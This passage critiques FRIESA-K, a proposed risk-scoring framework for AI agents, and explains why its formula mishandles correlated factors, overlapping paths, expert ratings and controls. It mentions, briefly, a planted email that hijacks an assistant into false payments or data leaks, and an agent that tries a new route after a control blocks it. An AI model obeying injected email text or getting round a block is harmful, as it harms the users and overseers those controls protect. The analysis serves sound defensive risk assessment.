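Karim and colleagues report that the penalty became the largest part of the score in hospital cases with a 12-hour window. With the weight of 0.85 used there, the same formula limits the penalty to 0.85 × 43,200 seconds = 36,720, less than 4% of the banking agent's score. Unless the software scales the penalty differently, the rest of the score must have been far smaller in the hospital cases than in the banking case. The effect of poor oversight on the score therefore depends on the units a developer chooses for severity.

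### What the composition theorem proves

By the paper's composition theorem, a valid path has a well-defined score if all five factors have values and the Markov chain yields K, and the formula then has the same form in every application. The proof consists of putting the values into the formula. A similar theorem would hold for a formula that added the factors instead of multiplying them, so the theorem isn't evidence that this formula measures risk correctly.

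Karim and colleagues call the framework composable because the same layers and formula apply to robots, banks and hospitals. With contracts, composition means that limits for the parts give a limit for the whole. The workshop where they presented the paper was closer to this second meaning, since it focused on dividing agents' work into modules with explicit interfaces and verifiable properties, according to DSN's *CRAI 2026* (2026). FRIESA-K has no rule for combining such properties, so if a company replaces its payment agent, the developer has to reassess every path that runs through that agent.

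The theorem also gives no rule for combining several paths. Suppose an attacker uses a planted email to take control of the assistant in 10% of months, and then has a 50% chance of causing a false payment and a 50% chance of causing a data leak. Each path has a monthly probability of 5%. Both paths start with the same event, so if the two later steps are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 10% × 75% = 7.5%, not the 10% that adding the paths would give.

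Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only single paths and does not handle the overlapping controls of systems with several agents. Security researchers have methods for this problem. *Aggregating Vulnerability Metrics in Enterprise Networks using Attack Graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) combines the routes through a company network into one probability of a breach, accounting for steps that several routes share.

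### Correlated factors and expert estimates

Multiplying the average values of several factors gives the average loss only if the factors are unrelated. In the following invented example, quiet and busy weeks are equally common, and forged invoices are both more frequent and more expensive in busy weeks:

| Threat | Quiet week | Busy week | Product of averages | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
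| Forged invoices | 1 × €1,000 | 9 × €9,000 | 5 × €5,000 = €25,000 | €41,000 |
| Stolen passwords | 6 × €5,000 | 6 × €5,000 | 6 × €5,000 = €30,000 | €30,000 |

A developer who relied on the products would deal with stolen passwords first, although forged invoices cost more.

Risk analysts raised this objection long before AI agents. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism, because it ignored correlations between its factors, its results did not add up across risks, and its inputs were subjective. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, stress that the missing correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. Describing FRIESA-K's scores as comparative therefore doesn't make them safe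 to use. Karim and colleagues state that their model treats the factors in the numerator as independent, and they list correlation as future work.

Attackers can also make the factors depend on the controls. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending against both attacks then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending against B alone. An analyst using the standard method, however, would predict attack B and so recommend defending only against it.

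FRIESA-K could make the same mistake, because K covers only one path. A control that blocks forged invoices lowers the score of that path, but the attacker may then try stolen passwords instead, which raises the frequency on another path. An agent that tries a new route after being blocked can have the same effect without any attacker.

Many of the inputs are expert judgments, which Karim and colleagues want to replace with measurements from systems in use. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 would be especially unsuitable, since a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 2. For radiation treatment, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that multiplying such ratings does not justify calling one risk twice as high as another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to consider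 how the steps of a scenario depend on each other. It also asks them to record their evidence and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

Karim and colleagues give two rules against double counting. Severity covers only the final consequence of a path, and any wider impact along the way belongs in amplification. Anything that makes attacks harder or recovery faster belongs only in K. A developer can easily break the second rule by measuring exploitability (E) on a system whose controls are already on. For example, if controls reduce successful attacks from 20% to 10%, K is 2. Entering the measured 10% as E and then dividing by K gives 5%, half the true rate.

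Controls can also overlap. Karim and colleagues let developers multiply the effects of separate controls as an approximation, but require a joint model when the controls affect each other. For example, two runs of a redactor that misses the same names each time must count as one control.

### A risk score and a risk bound

Testing can show that a risk bound is false. For example, if a developer states that at most 1% of episodes contain a leak and testers find leaks in 30 of 1,000 independent episodes, the statement is almost certainly false. The robot's score of 2,563,283 cannot be tested this way because it has no unit and does not predict how often anything will happen. Even a score in euros would be an average loss, which can be low when rare disasters are possible, so it could not replace a bound on the probability of a large loss.

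Scores are still useful for deciding what to examine first. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which scores agents by features such as their autonomy and access to tools, compared two versions of its formula. The versions ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but agreed on which of five risk categories an agent belonged in only 46% of the time. The paper recommends using the score to select agents for review and notice changes, not to certify agents.

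A developer could use part of FRIESA-K to bound the risk of catastrophe. Suppose tests show, with sufficient confidence, that a failure starts on a given path in at most 0.1% of episodes and leads to catastrophe in at most 50.6% of those cases. The risk from that path is at most 0.0506% per episode. For 20 such paths, the union bound limits the total risk to about 1% per episode, even if the paths share steps. This calculation requires a complete list of paths and measured limits on both rates, but not severity, amplification or K.
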